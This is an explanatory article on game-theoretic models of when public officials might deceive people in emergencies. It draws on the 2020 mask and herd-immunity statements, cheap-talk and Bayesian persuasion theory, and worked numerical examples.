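# Game-theoretic models of when authorities should deceive the public in emergencies

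## An official who knows more than the public: the basic game and its terms

Governments often know more about a danger than the people it threatens, and their announcements change what people do. Officials therefore have a reason to exaggerate the danger, play it down or lie about it whenever a false picture would bring a better response than a true one. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, offers a way to work out when such deception succeeds. The models come mostly from economics, where the study of strategic communication took its modern form in the early 1980s. In these models, people have some idea of what the official wants and discount what they hear accordingly.

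### The mask advice of 2020

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, posted a message that began "Seriously people- STOP BUYING MASKS!" In the post, reproduced by 10News, Adams wrote that masks were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public from the coronavirus, but that whole communities would be at risk if healthcare providers could not get them. Anthony Fauci, then director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, gave similar advice in an interview that CBS News published as *March 2020* (2020) on 8 March. "There's no reason to be walking around with a mask," he said. He said that masks might block some droplets but gave less protection than people thought, and that wearers tended to touch their faces. He added that if healthy people bought masks, there might be too few for those who needed them. At the time, the World Health Organization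 and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised healthy people to wear masks only when caring for the sick. On 3 April the CDC changed its advice and recommended cloth masks in public.

Officials have since given more than one reason for the early advice. The Hill's article *Fauci* reported that in June 2020 Fauci told the website TheStreet that masks had been "in very short supply" and health workers had to come first, adding that "masks work". According to Business Insider, he also said in that interview that the government now knew more about how well different types of mask performed. Adams defended the reversal a month later by saying, "When we learn better, we do better," as quoted in Axios' *Surgeon general defends reversal on face mask policy* (2020). The Daily Wire's *Surgeon General on prior anti-mask statements* quotes him as saying that the "primary reason"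 for the February advice was "because that's what the science said". Fauci gave the fullest explanation when congressional staff questioned him in January 2024. The House Oversight Committee's *Fauci Part 2 Transcript* (2024) records three reasons: the shortage, the lack of good evidence that masks worked outside hospitals, and a failure to appreciate that people without symptoms were causing much of the transmission.

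Many commentators took the talk of shortages as a confession. In *Public Health Tells Noble Lies*, Sandman (2022) drew on his long experience as a risk-communication consultant to argue that Fauci gave the advice in order to save masks for health workers, not because he believed it, and that Fauci later "acknowledged the lie". Noah Smith, in *Yes, experts will lie to you sometimes* on his economics blog Noahpinion, inferred from the June interview that experts had known all along that even cloth masks helped. *Disclosure in Epidemics* (Hu and Zhou, 2020) quotes the same interview on its first page as an example of officials managing beliefs to protect scarce supplies.

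This goes further than what Fauci said. In June he acknowledged a motive for discouraging purchases, but he did not say that he had believed in March that masks were useful. His statement that "masks work" reported what he thought in June. An official can want people not to buy masks and also believe that masks would do them little good. There is some evidence that Fauci believed this. The congressional questioners brought up an email in which he had privately told an acquaintance that the typical drugstore mask was not really effective at keeping out virus. The timing of the reversal also fits the reading that he was honest in March. *SciCheck Video* (2021), a fact-check from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, attributes the April change to growing evidence that people without symptoms were transmitting the virus. That evidence matters because the case for masking everybody rests on wearers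 who do not know they are infectious.

In *Book excerpt*, the economist Joshua Gans took a middle position. He allowed that "technically, no one had lied" in saying that ordinary masks did not fully protect the wearer, but officials went further and falsely told people that masks had no health value, when they could still protect others from the wearer. Gans also wrote that officials had learned nothing new before they reversed themselves, though the evidence about symptomless spread counts against this. He was right about the wording, however. "We have no good evidence that masks help the public" is a different claim from "masks are not effective", and Adams made the second when the evidence supported only the first. Judging by the public record, officials most likely had sincere doubts about masks and also wanted to protect supplies, and the overstatement served that second aim. Outsiders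 cannot say how much each motive contributed.

### State, message, belief, action

A model of this situation starts with an official who knows something the public does not and who wants something. Modelers then work out what the public should conclude from the official's words. They do not have to settle what Adams or Fauci privately thought.

The standard version has two players, a sender (the official) and a receiver (the public). Sobel (2019) sets out the order of play in *Lying and Deception in Games*. Chance first picks the state, which is the fact that the official will know and the public will not, such as whether a new threat is severe or mild. The public knows how likely each state was at the start, and these probabilities are its prior. The official observes the state and sends a message. The public uses the message to revise its prior into a posterior, then acts. Each side receives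 a payoff, a number that measures how much it likes the outcome. Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it does not itself lower the official's payoff and the public cannot check it before acting. Most emergency announcements come close to this.

In the numerical example used throughout, a threat is severe with probability 1/3 and mild with probability 2/3. The public can take precautions or carry on as usual. It gets a payoff of 1 if it takes precautions against a severe threat or carries on as usual in a mild one, and 0 otherwise. The official gets a payoff of 1 whenever the public takes precautions, whether the threat is severe or mild.

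| | Threat is severe (probability 1/3) | Threat is mild (probability 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Public takes precautions | official 1, public 1 | official 1, public 0 |
| Public carries on as usual | official 0, public 0 | official 0, public 1 |

Suppose the public believes the threat is severe with probability q. Its expected payoff is then q from taking precautions and 1 − q from carrying on as normal, so it takes precautions only if q is at least 1/2. At exactly 1/2 the public is indifferent, and the example assumes it takes precautions. The threshold is 1/2 because the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If being caught unprepared were nine times as bad as taking a needless precaution, people would act at a probability of 1/10, and the official would have much less reason to mislead them.

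An official might want precautions even in mild cases, either because one person's precautions may protect others who have no say or because the official expects more blame for a disaster than for a false alarm. The two sides then agree when the threat is severe and disagree when it is mild. If the official always tells the truth and the public believes it, the public takes precautions a third of the time, which gives the official an average payoff of 1/3 and the public the maximum of 1. If the official never says anything, the public's belief that the threat is severe stays at its prior of 1/3, below the threshold for acting, so the public never takes precautions. The official then gets 0, and the public gets 2/3 because carrying on is the right choice in two emergencies out of three.

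### What a listener should believe

Between total honesty and total silence lie rules that mix truth and falsehood, and to judge those the public needs Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence. For a message m it reads:

probability of "severe" after m = (chance of m if severe × prior of severe) ÷ (overall chance of m)

A listener should judge a message by how often the threat is severe when the official sends it. Consider an official who announces "severe" in every severe emergency and in a quarter of the mild ones. Of twelve typical emergencies, four are severe and eight are mild, so the official raises six alarms, four for severe threats and two for mild ones. After an alarm, a listener who knows the official's habits should therefore put the probability of a severe threat at 4/6, or 2/3. This listener is less sure than a trusting one, who would be certain, but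 the probability is above 1/2, so the public still takes precautions.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, together with beliefs that fit them, from which neither side gains by departing alone. The official's habit of raising the alarm in a quarter of mild cases is not part of an equilibrium if the official can send any message without penalty. As long as the public acts on alarms, an official facing a mild threat earns 1 by raising one and 0 by telling the truth, and so would raise the alarm every time. The public could work this out and would stop believing that alarms were genuine two times in three. Something has to hold the official to the habit, perhaps a rule laid down in advance, a risk of getting caught, or the value of being believed in the next emergency.

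Playing a danger down is the same game with the labels reversed. Suppose the official fears a panic and gains 1 whenever people carry on as usual. Suppose also that people carry on only if they think the probability that the threat is mild is at least 1/2, and that the prior probability is 1/3. "Mild" replaces "severe", carrying on replaces taking precautions, and the arithmetic stays the same. An official steering people away from masks is playing this version, with "masks will not help you" as the message that produces the response the official wants.

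Hu and Zhou's model of crowded hospitals has the same constraint. The health authority wants people at low risk to think a disease is less severe than it is, so that they leave the beds to others. But people who understand the authority's reporting rule will settle on the intermediate estimate it wants only if it gives the same report in some cases where the disease is milder than that estimate, so it has to overstate the threat in those cases to understate it in more severe ones.

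### Lies, deception and damage

Sobel's definitions distinguish several things in the game that people treat as one in everyday speech. The definitions differ in how much one needs to know about the listener.

Identifying a lie requires no knowledge of the listener. Some messages have an accepted meaning of the form "the state is one of these". Such a message is a lie if the sender believes the true state is not among those named, and it is true if the state is among them. It is the whole truth only if it names the actual state and no others. The sender's intentions don't matter under this definition, whereas many philosophers require an intention to mislead.

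Deception does depend on the listener. A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the receiver with beliefs nearer to the truth. Sobel makes "nearer" precise as follows. Message m is deceptive in a given state if there is another available message n, after which the receiver gives the true state some positive probability, such that

beliefs after m = p × (beliefs after n) + (1 − p) × (beliefs that rule out the truth)

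for some p that is at least 0 and less than 1. The beliefs that m produces are, in other words, the beliefs n would have produced, diluted with error. With only two states the condition becomes very simple: m is deceptive if some other message would have led the public to give the true state a higher probability. In the example above, an alarm in a mild emergency leaves the public giving "mild" a probability of 1/3, when the message "mild" would have brought it to 1. The alarm is deceptive, with p equal to 1/3.

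Sobel's definition of deception compares the official's message with other messages the official could have sent, not with what the public believed beforehand. Sobel rejects prior beliefs as the standard partly because it would sometimes count a sender as deceptive when the message had influenced no one. A partial disclosure that makes the public's beliefs more accurate is therefore still deceptive if a fuller disclosure would have made them more accurate still.

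Finally, a message is damaging if another message would have led the receiver to choose a better action for the receiver in the actual state. A false alarm in a mild emergency damages the public because people take precautions they do not need. Deception can also occur without damage. Sobel mentions the doctor who spares a patient the details of a terminal diagnosis, and the paternalist who misleads people to keep them from harming themselves. Most people who defend official deception claim to be describing cases like these.

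So a lie need not deceive. Sellers inflate their claims and referees overpraise job candidates, but nobody ends up with a false belief if readers know how much to discount the words. An emergency agency could develop the same habit. If it always called severe threats "catastrophic" and mild threats "severe", and everyone knew this, every announcement about a mild threat would be a lie, but the public would still learn exactly how serious the threat was.

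A speaker can also deceive people without lying. A true statement can lead people to the wrong conclusion when they expect a fuller statement, or when they draw an inference from it that the speaker could have prevented. Psychologists call the deliberate use of true statements to mislead "paltering".

### Four messages put to the test

An official who says "severe" when the threat is mild is lying, but whether the lie deceives depends on the audience. People who take the official literally will rule out a mild threat. People who know that the official raises false alarms in a quarter of mild cases will still give a mild threat one chance in three. If people have stopped listening, so that no message changes their beliefs, the official cannot deceive them. Their beliefs may be wrong, but the official's message did not cause the error.

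Silence has no accepted meaning, so it cannot be a lie. Suppose the public learns nothing from it and stays at its prior. If the threat is severe, and the official could have said so and been believed, silence is both deceptive and damaging, because the public gives the truth a probability of 1/3 instead of 1 and fails to protect itself. If the threat is mild, silence is still deceptive, because the public gives "mild" a probability of 2/3 when it could have been certain. But it does no damage, since people carry on as usual, as they would have if told the truth. Calling this "deceptive" may seem too harsh, and Sobel concedes that the general definition may be too broad. People who expect officials to speak up about serious threats, however, will take silence as good news instead of staying at their prior, so silence about a severe threat will deceive them more.

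A vague statement such as "the threat may be mild or severe" is true whatever the state, but it never tells the whole truth. A literal-minded public learns nothing from it, so it has the same effect as silence. Vague statements in real emergencies are usually less neutral. In late March 2020, Mike Ryan of the World Health Organization said, as quoted by Gans, that there was "no specific evidence" that mask-wearing by the mass population had any potential benefit. This may well have been an accurate report of the research, but many listeners would have taken it to mean that masks did not work. The statement would be deceptive, though not a lie, if a speaker privately thought that masks probably helped and could have said so. It would be neither if the speaker had no such opinion.

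The fourth message, from later in 2020, concerns herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that an infection dies out. Early data suggested that each infected person passed the virus to about three others, so about two people in three would have to be immune. Most experts, including Fauci, therefore gave a figure of 60 to 70 per cent. In the autumn he began to say 70 to 75 per cent, and in mid-December he said "75, 80, 85 per cent". In a New York Times interview, which Deccan Herald reprinted as *How much herd immunity is enough*, he attributed the change partly to new science and partly to a sense that the country was ready to hear what he really thought. He had kept to the lower figure while polls showed only about half of Americans willing to take a vaccine. When willingness rose, he said, "I thought, 'I can nudge this up a bit'". He put the real range at 70 to 90 per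 cent, but said he would not say 90 because it might discourage people.

By his own account, Fauci had shaded his earlier figures downward, and each increase brought the public number closer to his private one. KTVU's *Fauci claims herd immunity numbers were 'guestimates,' settles on 75-80%* reported that days later he denied having moved the goalposts deliberately and called the figures "guestimates".

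It is hard to say whether "70 to 75 per cent" was a lie, because Fauci did not know the state. The figure lay inside the range he thought possible but left out much of that range. Sobel is unsure how to classify such statements. If a forecaster's information implies a 95 per cent chance of rain and the forecaster announces 5 per cent, Sobel would want to call that a lie. One can do so by treating the forecaster's own probabilities as the state being reported. By that standard, a figure offered as Fauci's best estimate was a lie if his real best estimate was higher, and his interview suggests that for some weeks it was.

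The charge of deception is easier to sustain. Fauci could have said "somewhere between 70 and 90 per cent, and nobody knows", which is close to what he told the reporter, and people who believed him would have had a more accurate picture. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist quoted in the same article, gave a similar answer when he said that nobody knew the numbers to put into the equations. Nobody has shown that the lower figure did any damage. It may have helped some people if it encouraged them to accept a vaccine that was good for them. Anyone who planned around an early return to normal life had more cause for complaint.

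### Stable and self-defeating deception

To judge whether deceiving the public works, it helps to treat deception as something an official does in a certain share of cases, and to ask what happens once the public knows about the practice.

A deception is stable if it still works when the public knows how often the official deceives and why. Poker players know that their opponents bluff, but they still sometimes fold to a large bet because large bets come from good hands often enough. Similarly, the official can raise false alarms in a quarter of mild emergencies and the public will still act on the alarms, as long as something holds the official to that rate. The public then takes precautions in six emergencies out of twelve, up from four under complete honesty, and the official's average payoff rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The public is worse off than it would be with an honest official, because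 two of those six precautions are needless. It still does better by listening, because it acts correctly in ten cases out of twelve and would manage only eight if it ignored every announcement. Sobel makes the general point that a rational receiver in a cheap-talk game knows some messages will mislead, but still prefers them to no information at all.

Sobel also gives an example, adapted from work by the economist Kristóf Madarász, in which the threat of an audit limits lying. The sender gains from making a favourable report but incurs a larger penalty if an audit exposes it as false. The receiver bears the cost of an audit and orders one only when that cost is low. In equilibrium the sender tells the truth when the news is good and sometimes lies when it is bad. Although both sides understand the situation perfectly, the lies still deceive the receiver whenever an audit would cost too much.

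A deception is self-defeating if, once the public expects it, it leaves the official worse off than honesty would. If the same official raises false alarms in three-quarters of mild emergencies, there are ten alarms in every twelve emergencies, and only four of them are genuine. The probability of a severe threat after an alarm is then 4/10, which is below the threshold, so the public carries on as usual even when the alarm is real. The official's payoff falls to 0, compared with 1/3 under honesty.

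A commentator at Econlib, writing about the mask advice and the herd-immunity figures, described how a practice can gradually move in this direction. Once officials choose some messages for their effect, people hearing any later message, even a sincere one, have to ask whether the officials believe it, are overstating their certainty, or are withholding something they fear the public would take badly.

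Both terms describe deceptions that the public expects. In February 2020 most Americans had no particular reason to think that a Surgeon General would slant advice about masks, and people who do not expect to be misled can easily be misled. Gans, who was one of them, told his colleagues that wearing a mask while travelling was stupid. When the advice changed, his family had no masks and had trouble finding any.

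## A single announcement: when a false message can work

In the running example, the official gains whenever people take precautions, even against a mild threat. An official who cares about everybody equally can have this preference too, and so can want each person to believe something false.

### Why a well-meaning official may want people misinformed

Someone deciding whether to go to a party during an epidemic weighs the fun against the risk of falling ill, and may give little thought to the people they could infect. Colo and Pommey (2026), in *Communication Failure*, modelled an expert who counts everybody's harm and speaks to people who each count only their own. Their main case is climate change, but they name public health as another application. In their illustrative formula, each person chooses an amount of activity e and receives

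e − e²/2 − φ × (everyone's total activity)²/2

Here φ measures how badly the activity hurts each person, and only the expert knows its value.

With ten people and a φ of 0.1, each person increases their activity until the extra benefit to them, 1 − e, equals the extra harm to them, φ times the total, so they all stop at 1/2. The expert, who counts the harm to all ten, would like each of them to stop at 1/11. People would choose 1/11 only if they thought φ was 1, so the expert would like to exaggerate the danger tenfold to make up for each person ignoring the harm to the other nine.

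Now suppose everybody knows that φ lies somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. Even if φ is really 0.1, the expert wants people to believe it is 0.5. People can work this out, so they learn nothing from being told 0.5. Colo and Pommey find that communication tends to fail when many people contribute to the harm, when each person suffers little from any one contribution, and when the range of uncertainty is narrow. They think experts usually report what they know honestly, but audiences discount it because they see that the experts' aims differ from their own.

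Officials and the public may also weigh health against livelihood differently. De Véricourt, Gurkan and Wang (2021), in *Informing the Public About a Pandemic*, found that a government has reason to downplay an epidemic if it puts the economy far ahead of health, and to exaggerate it if it puts health far ahead of the economy. Officials may also deceive the public because they fear panic or hoarding.

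Some of the demand for slanted announcements may come from the public. *Political economy of shelter in place compliance*, a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, models people who prefer a mild response to a pandemic for themselves but vote for a stricter one because it restrains others. They therefore want the information that guides their own choices to be slanted differently from public announcements. They cannot all have accurate information while everyone else is misled.

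### One warning, with no past or future

No warning can persuade people to take precautions if the official speaks only once, nobody can check the message before acting, and nobody will hold it against the official later. The official would issue any persuasive warning in every emergency, including mild ones. But a warning issued in every emergency gives people no information about the current one, so the public would stay at its prior of 1/3 and carry on as usual.

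In *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, Little (2023) proves a general version of this result, using a game with two states, two actions and the same threshold of 1/2. If the sender cares only about the response and always wants more of it, no message can bring a better response than the public would have given without one. Little also shows that no reporting habit can raise the average belief of people who understand it. If hearing "severe" makes them more worried, not hearing it must make them less worried, and over many emergencies the two effects cancel out.

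This outcome, in which the official's messages carry no information and the public ignores them, is called babbling. Sobel notes that babbling is always an equilibrium of a cheap-talk game. The official gains nothing by making messages informative if the public ignores them, and the public has no reason to heed uninformative messages. In the running example, no better outcome is available. At most, a message might shift beliefs slightly, but not past the threshold, so behaviour would stay the same.

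Both sides do worse than they would if the official were honest and people trusted him or her. The official averages 0 instead of 1/3, and the public averages 2/3 instead of 1. The loss comes in severe emergencies, when the official and the public want the same thing but the official cannot convince people that the warning is true.

### When interests partly agree

Most officials care to some extent about whether the public makes the right choice. Little represents this with a number b between 0 and 1. The official's payoff is b if people take precautions, plus (1 − b) times the public's own payoff. The running example has b = 1. If people believe the official, then in a mild emergency the official gets 1 − b from telling the truth and b from raising a false alarm. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium if b is at most 1/2, meaning that the official gives the public's payoff at least as much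 weight as getting precautions. If b is even slightly higher, the official cannot be both completely honest and completely trusted.

This sharp break comes from having only two states and two actions. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the paper that founded the modern study of cheap talk, Crawford and Sobel showed that credibility fades more gradually when there are many degrees of severity. A sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's will in effect report only a range that contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was right.

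Suppose severity runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The public wants its level of precaution to equal the severity, and the official wants it to be 10 points higher. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual level of precaution and the level it wants. If people believed exact figures, an official who saw a severity of 25 would announce 35, so exact figures cannot be credible. But the official could instead say only "below 30" or "above 30". People would then respond with the average of the announced range, which is 15 or 65. An official who sees 25 wants a response of 35. Telling the truth leads to 15, which is 20 points too low, and lying leads to 65, which is 30 points too high, so the official tells the truth. The cutoff is 30 because at that severity the official wants a response of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65.

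Vagueness makes the official credible because it rules out small exaggerations. The official could then only exaggerate by a lot, which would lead the public to take more precaution than the official wants. Even a small disagreement greatly limits how much detail the official can credibly give. By the standard formula for this example, a disagreement of 10 points allows at most two categories, 5 points allows three, and 1 point allows seven. At 25 points or more, the only possible outcome is "babbling", in which the message conveys no information.

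This vagueness does not make people take more precaution on average. They choose 15 in 30 per cent of cases and 65 in the other 70 per cent, which averages 50, the same average as if they always knew the truth. Sobel points out that one can read such messages as true but incomplete.

### Guo's pandemic model

Liang Guo's *The Credibility of Communication in a Pandemic* (2024) applies this kind of analysis to social distancing. In the model, a government has private information about how severe a disease is and wants to influence how much people isolate themselves. It has two possible reasons to misreport. People may not fully consider the infections they pass on, and the government may give too much or too little weight to the costs of isolation compared with public health. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium if and only if the severity levels the public considers possible are not too close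 together.

An example, which is not Guo's own, shows how closeness can matter. Suppose people would cut their contacts by 20 per cent for a mild disease and 30 per cent for a severe one, and the government wants 10 points more in each case. If the disease is mild, the government can get the 30 per cent it wants by calling the disease severe. It will lie, and people will stop believing it. But if people would cut contacts by 60 per cent for a severe disease, the same lie overshoots the government's target by 30 points, while the truth falls only 10 points short, so the government does better by being honest. For the government to have no reason to lie in this example, the gap between the two responses has to be at least 20 points, twice the size of the disagreement.

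According to Guo, a wider gap between the mild and the severe disease does not always make the government more credible, because its disagreement with the public may grow too. For example, a government that worries more than the public about the economy may still agree that a mild disease calls for a 20 per cent cut in contacts. For a severe disease, people would cut contacts by 60 per cent, while the government wants 45. Telling the truth about a severe disease would lead to 15 points more distancing than the government wants, and calling the disease mild would lead to 25 points less, so the government tells the truth. If the severe disease were worse, people might cut contacts by 90 per cent while the government wanted only 50. The truth would then lead to 40 points too much distancing and the lie to 30 too little, so the government would play the disease down.

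Guo also finds that a government growing more concerned about the costs of distancing may become either more or less trustworthy. This makes sense if the two reasons for misreporting offset each other. A government that worries about infections passed to others wants more distancing than people choose for themselves. Some concern for the economy brings the amount it wants closer to the amount they choose, which makes the government easier to believe. With further concern, the government wants less distancing than people choose and has a reason to understate the danger.

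Guo's most surprising finding is that more credible communication can lower social welfare. A modified version of the running example shows one way this could happen. Suppose the probability of a severe threat is 0.6, so that people with no further information always take precautions. Suppose also that taking a precaution against a mild threat lowers a person's own payoff by 1 but spares other people harm worth 2 in total. If an independent laboratory begins to announce the truth and people believe it, they all stop taking precautions in the 40 per cent of emergencies that are mild. Each person then gains 1 by stopping but loses 2 because everyone else stops, so everyone ends up worse off. Colo and Pommey similarly found that in some cases an expert who wants the best for everybody can inform people credibly but would expect to gain nothing by it.

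These examples mean that someone who wants the best outcome for the public may not always want the public to be well informed. They do not justify lying, because a government that lied to keep people taking precautions would still need the public to believe it.

### Listeners who take the official literally

So far everyone in the model has understood what the official wants, but in practice some people take official statements at face value, as Gans and many others did with the mask advice. Suppose a share α of the public are literal believers, who take precautions if the official says "severe" and carry on as normal if the message is "mild". The rest are sceptics, who understand the official's incentives. The official's payoff is now the share of people who take precautions.

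In one equilibrium, the official says "severe" every time. Sceptics learn nothing from this and carry on as usual. Believers take precautions in every emergency, so the official gets α.

| | Official's average payoff | Each believer's payoff | Each sceptic's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official is honest and everyone trusts the message | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Always "severe"; no believers | 0 | none present | 2/3 |
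| Always "severe"; a quarter are believers | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Always "severe"; half are believers | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The official does better by lying than by being honest and trusted only if more than a third of the public are believers, because trusted honesty would lead people to take precautions in a third of emergencies. If only a quarter are believers, the official would do better being honest and trusted, but cannot earn that trust by telling the truth once, because the sceptics know that an official facing a mild threat would be tempted to lie.

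Believers do worst. They take precautions in every emergency and are right a third of the time, whereas they would be right two-thirds of the time if they ignored the official. Sceptics are not fooled, but they also lose, because they no longer have a source that could have told them when to act. Even where the deception is beneficial, it is not stable in the sense defined earlier, because it depends on people who do not understand what the official is doing.

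Vincent Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) models deception of an enemy with a similar mixture of naive and rational players. Its opening example is the Allied invasion of France in 1944, when the Allies feigned an attack at Calais and landed in Normandy. According to Ottaviani and Squintani's *Naive audience and communication bias* (2006), the players in Crawford's model communicate about planned actions before a version of matching pennies, in which one side wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Crawford found that in some cases rational players exploit naive opponents without fooling rational ones, while in others the rational players' unpredictability also protects the naive ones.

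Crawford's results do not carry over easily to emergencies. A wartime lie is meant to make the enemy err, whereas an official who cares about citizens has to count their mistakes as harm. An official facing a severe threat also badly needs people to believe the truth, while the Allies never wanted the Germans to believe a true announcement about the landing.

### Inflated language and who pays for it

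The official in the running example always wants more precaution, but many real officials want it only up to a point. An official who wants people to see fewer friends, for example, may not want them to stop going to the doctor. Ottaviani and Squintani study a sender of this kind, who wants the receiver to respond somewhat more strongly than is best for the receiver, but not as strongly as possible. The receiver takes the message literally with probability α and otherwise sees through it. For a large public, α can stand for the share of people who believe the message.

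If the state has no upper limit, Ottaviani and Squintani find an equilibrium with a simple formula:

announced severity = true severity + b/α

where b is the gap between the response the official wants and the one that is best for the public. Return to the official who wants 10 points more precaution than the public does, and suppose half the public are believers. The official adds 20 points to every figure. Sceptics subtract 20 and work out the exact truth, so their response is 10 points lower than the official wants. Believers respond to the announced figure, which is 10 points more than the official wants. A slightly larger exaggeration would move the sceptics closer to the target and the believers further away, and the two effects exactly balance.

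The exaggeration grows as the share of believers shrinks. If only a fifth of the public are believers, the official adds 50 points, because each believer's error must be larger to balance the temptation to influence so many sceptics. Believers then respond 40 points more strongly than even the official wants. Measured by squared distance, the official's average loss is four times the loss from an honest announcement that everyone trusted. The official does as well as with that honest announcement when half the public are believers, and better only when they are a majority.

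The official cannot solve this problem just by telling the truth. If half the public are believers and the official honestly announces 40, sceptics who expect the usual exaggeration will conclude that the severity is only 20. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, finds the same problem when nobody is naive but lying is costly, perhaps because an audit may expose the lie, faking the evidence takes work, or the sender dislikes lying. Senders nearly always exaggerate, receivers discount their claims, and the senders bear the cost of lying without systematically fooling anyone.

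Literal believers have a similar effect to lying costs because a sender who exaggerates too much suffers from their overreaction. Kartik shows that one can treat believers mathematically as a particular kind of lying cost. In the running example, a penalty of at least 1 for every false alarm would be enough to make honesty an equilibrium. Smaller penalties can still help when there are many degrees of severity. On a scale from 0 to 1, let the lying cost be k times the square of the lie's size. In Kartik's example, announcements then carry some information until the disagreement b reaches k + 1/4, whereas cheap talk becomes useless once b reaches 1/4.

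Sceptics can gain from the presence of believers in this case. With a disagreement of 10 points and no believers, the public learns only whether severity is below or above 30. If half the public are believers, sceptics can learn the exact figure over part of the range, at the believers' expense. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that educating the public to distrust biased advice may therefore reduce the information that gets through to everyone. Reducing the official's bias does not have this side effect. Neither does education in the running example, because the official always warns and the warnings therefore carry no information. There, a believer who becomes a sceptic raises their own payoff from 1/3 to 2/3, and no other member of the public is worse off.

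Real warning scales usually have a maximum, which limits how far an official can exaggerate. If the scale stops at 100, an official who normally adds 20 points cannot do so for a severity of 90. Ottaviani and Squintani's equilibrium for a limited scale therefore reveals the exact truth only at lower severities, while the worst cases share a few messages. Kartik finds the same pattern when lying carries a penalty, and some of this bunching remains however large the penalty is. An agency that describes moderate threats in nearly its strongest terms will struggle to tell people when something much worse arrives.

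Giving a range instead of a figure does not solve the problem. In Kartik's extension to vague statements, people treat a range such as "between 40 and 80" as a claim of its lowest value, 40, because an official who wants them to worry would have named a higher number if it were true.

Ying Chen's model, as Kartik describes it, includes both officials who always tell the truth and listeners who take messages literally. The other officials still inflate their claims. Ottaviani and Squintani report that as the shares of honest officials and believers shrink towards zero, the outcome approaches the most informative of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. So even a very small chance of meeting an honest speaker or a trusting listener can help rule out babbling when the two sides' interests are close enough.

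Laboratory experiments support much of this account. Ottaviani and Squintani compared their predictions with experiments in which volunteers played sender-receiver games with few states. Senders inflated their messages, and some receivers believed them. Receivers still learned more than they would have if everyone had been fully rational, and they learned least from the highest messages.

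## Exaggerating by a rule the public knows

A one-off warning from an official who always wants precautions cannot persuade people who understand that motive. A warning can persuade them if the official picks a reporting rule before learning anything about the threat, tells the public the rule, and cannot depart from it later. Economists call the ability to do this "commitment". Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out how a sender with commitment can best steer a listener who knows the rule and updates their beliefs correctly.

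### Warning in half of the mild cases

Suppose the official in the running example warns in every severe emergency and in half of the mild ones. In twelve typical emergencies, the official gives eight warnings, four of them false. After a warning, the probability of a severe threat is 1/2, just enough for people to take precautions. People therefore take precautions in eight of the twelve emergencies, twice as many as under an honest official.

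The public does not benefit from this rule. People act correctly in eight of the twelve emergencies, namely the four severe ones and the four mild ones for which no warning is issued. They would do equally well if they ignored every announcement and carried on as usual.

| Share of mild emergencies in which the official warns | Probability of "severe" after a warning | Official's average payoff | Public's average payoff |
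|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| A quarter | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Half | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Three-quarters | 2/5 | 0 | 2/3 |

No other rule gives the official more than 2/3. As Little showed, the public's beliefs have to average out to the prior under any rule:

(chance of a warning × belief after a warning) + (chance of no warning × belief after no warning) = 1/3

People comply only if their belief after a warning is at least 1/2, and their belief after no warning cannot be less than 0. The probability of a warning that works is therefore at most (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

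Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method is to graph the sender's payoff against the listener's belief. In the running example, the graph is flat at 0 until the belief reaches 1/2, then jumps to 1. If a rule produces two different beliefs, the official's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining those two points on the graph. The best available line runs from a payoff of 0 at belief 0 to a payoff of 1 at belief 1/2. Its height at the prior of 1/3 is 2/3, which is the official's average payoff. If the graph curved upwards throughout, the official would do best to reveal everything, and if it curved downwards throughout, to reveal nothing.

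"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case, facing a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Three defendants in ten are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all the guilty and three in seven of the innocent, so the judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants, despite knowing that 70 per cent of all defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

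In this example the law requires the prosecutor to report the full result, so the prosecutor can persuade only by choosing which investigation to run. An emergency agency could do something similar without deciding at random whether to warn about each mild threat. A flood agency, for example, could set its alarm at a river level low enough that every dangerous flood and half of the harmless rises would reach it. Each warning would then truthfully report that the river had passed that level.

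The official's rule leaves people exactly indifferent after a warning, and the example assumes that they then comply. This assumption matters little, because if the official warned in 49 per cent of mild cases instead of half, the probability of a severe threat after a warning would be slightly above 1/2, and people would have a reason to act. An official who also cared about the public's payoff, but gave it less weight than getting precautions, would still warn in half of the mild cases, and one who gave it more weight would be honest.

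The public's payoff in the table depends only on whether each person's precautions suit the threat to that person. Suppose, as in the earlier independent laboratory example, that each precaution against a mild threat also spares other people harm worth 2. False alarms then lead to needless precautions in a third of all emergencies, and the average person gets 2/3 + 2/3, or 4/3, compared with 1 under honesty. A rule of exaggerating can therefore benefit the people it misleads, but only through its effect on what everyone else does.

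### Health, the economy and epidemics

In *Informing the Public About a Pandemic*, de Véricourt, Gurkan and Wang apply this method to a disease that may be mild or severe. Each person either stays at home, which is a much greater burden for some people than for others, or goes out and risks infection. The risk rises with the severity of the disease and the share of people who go out. The government chooses its reporting rule in advance and tries to minimise a weighted sum of the harm to health and the burden of staying at home.

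Let λ, between 0 and 1, be the weight on the economy. *Informing the Public About a Pandemic* proves that full transparency is best for every λ from 1/2 to 4/5. Exaggeration can be best only if λ is below 1/2, and downplaying only if it is above 4/5. When λ is near 0 or 1, disclosing nothing may be best. A government that exaggerates always reports a severe disease as severe and sometimes reports a mild one as severe too. One that downplays does the reverse.

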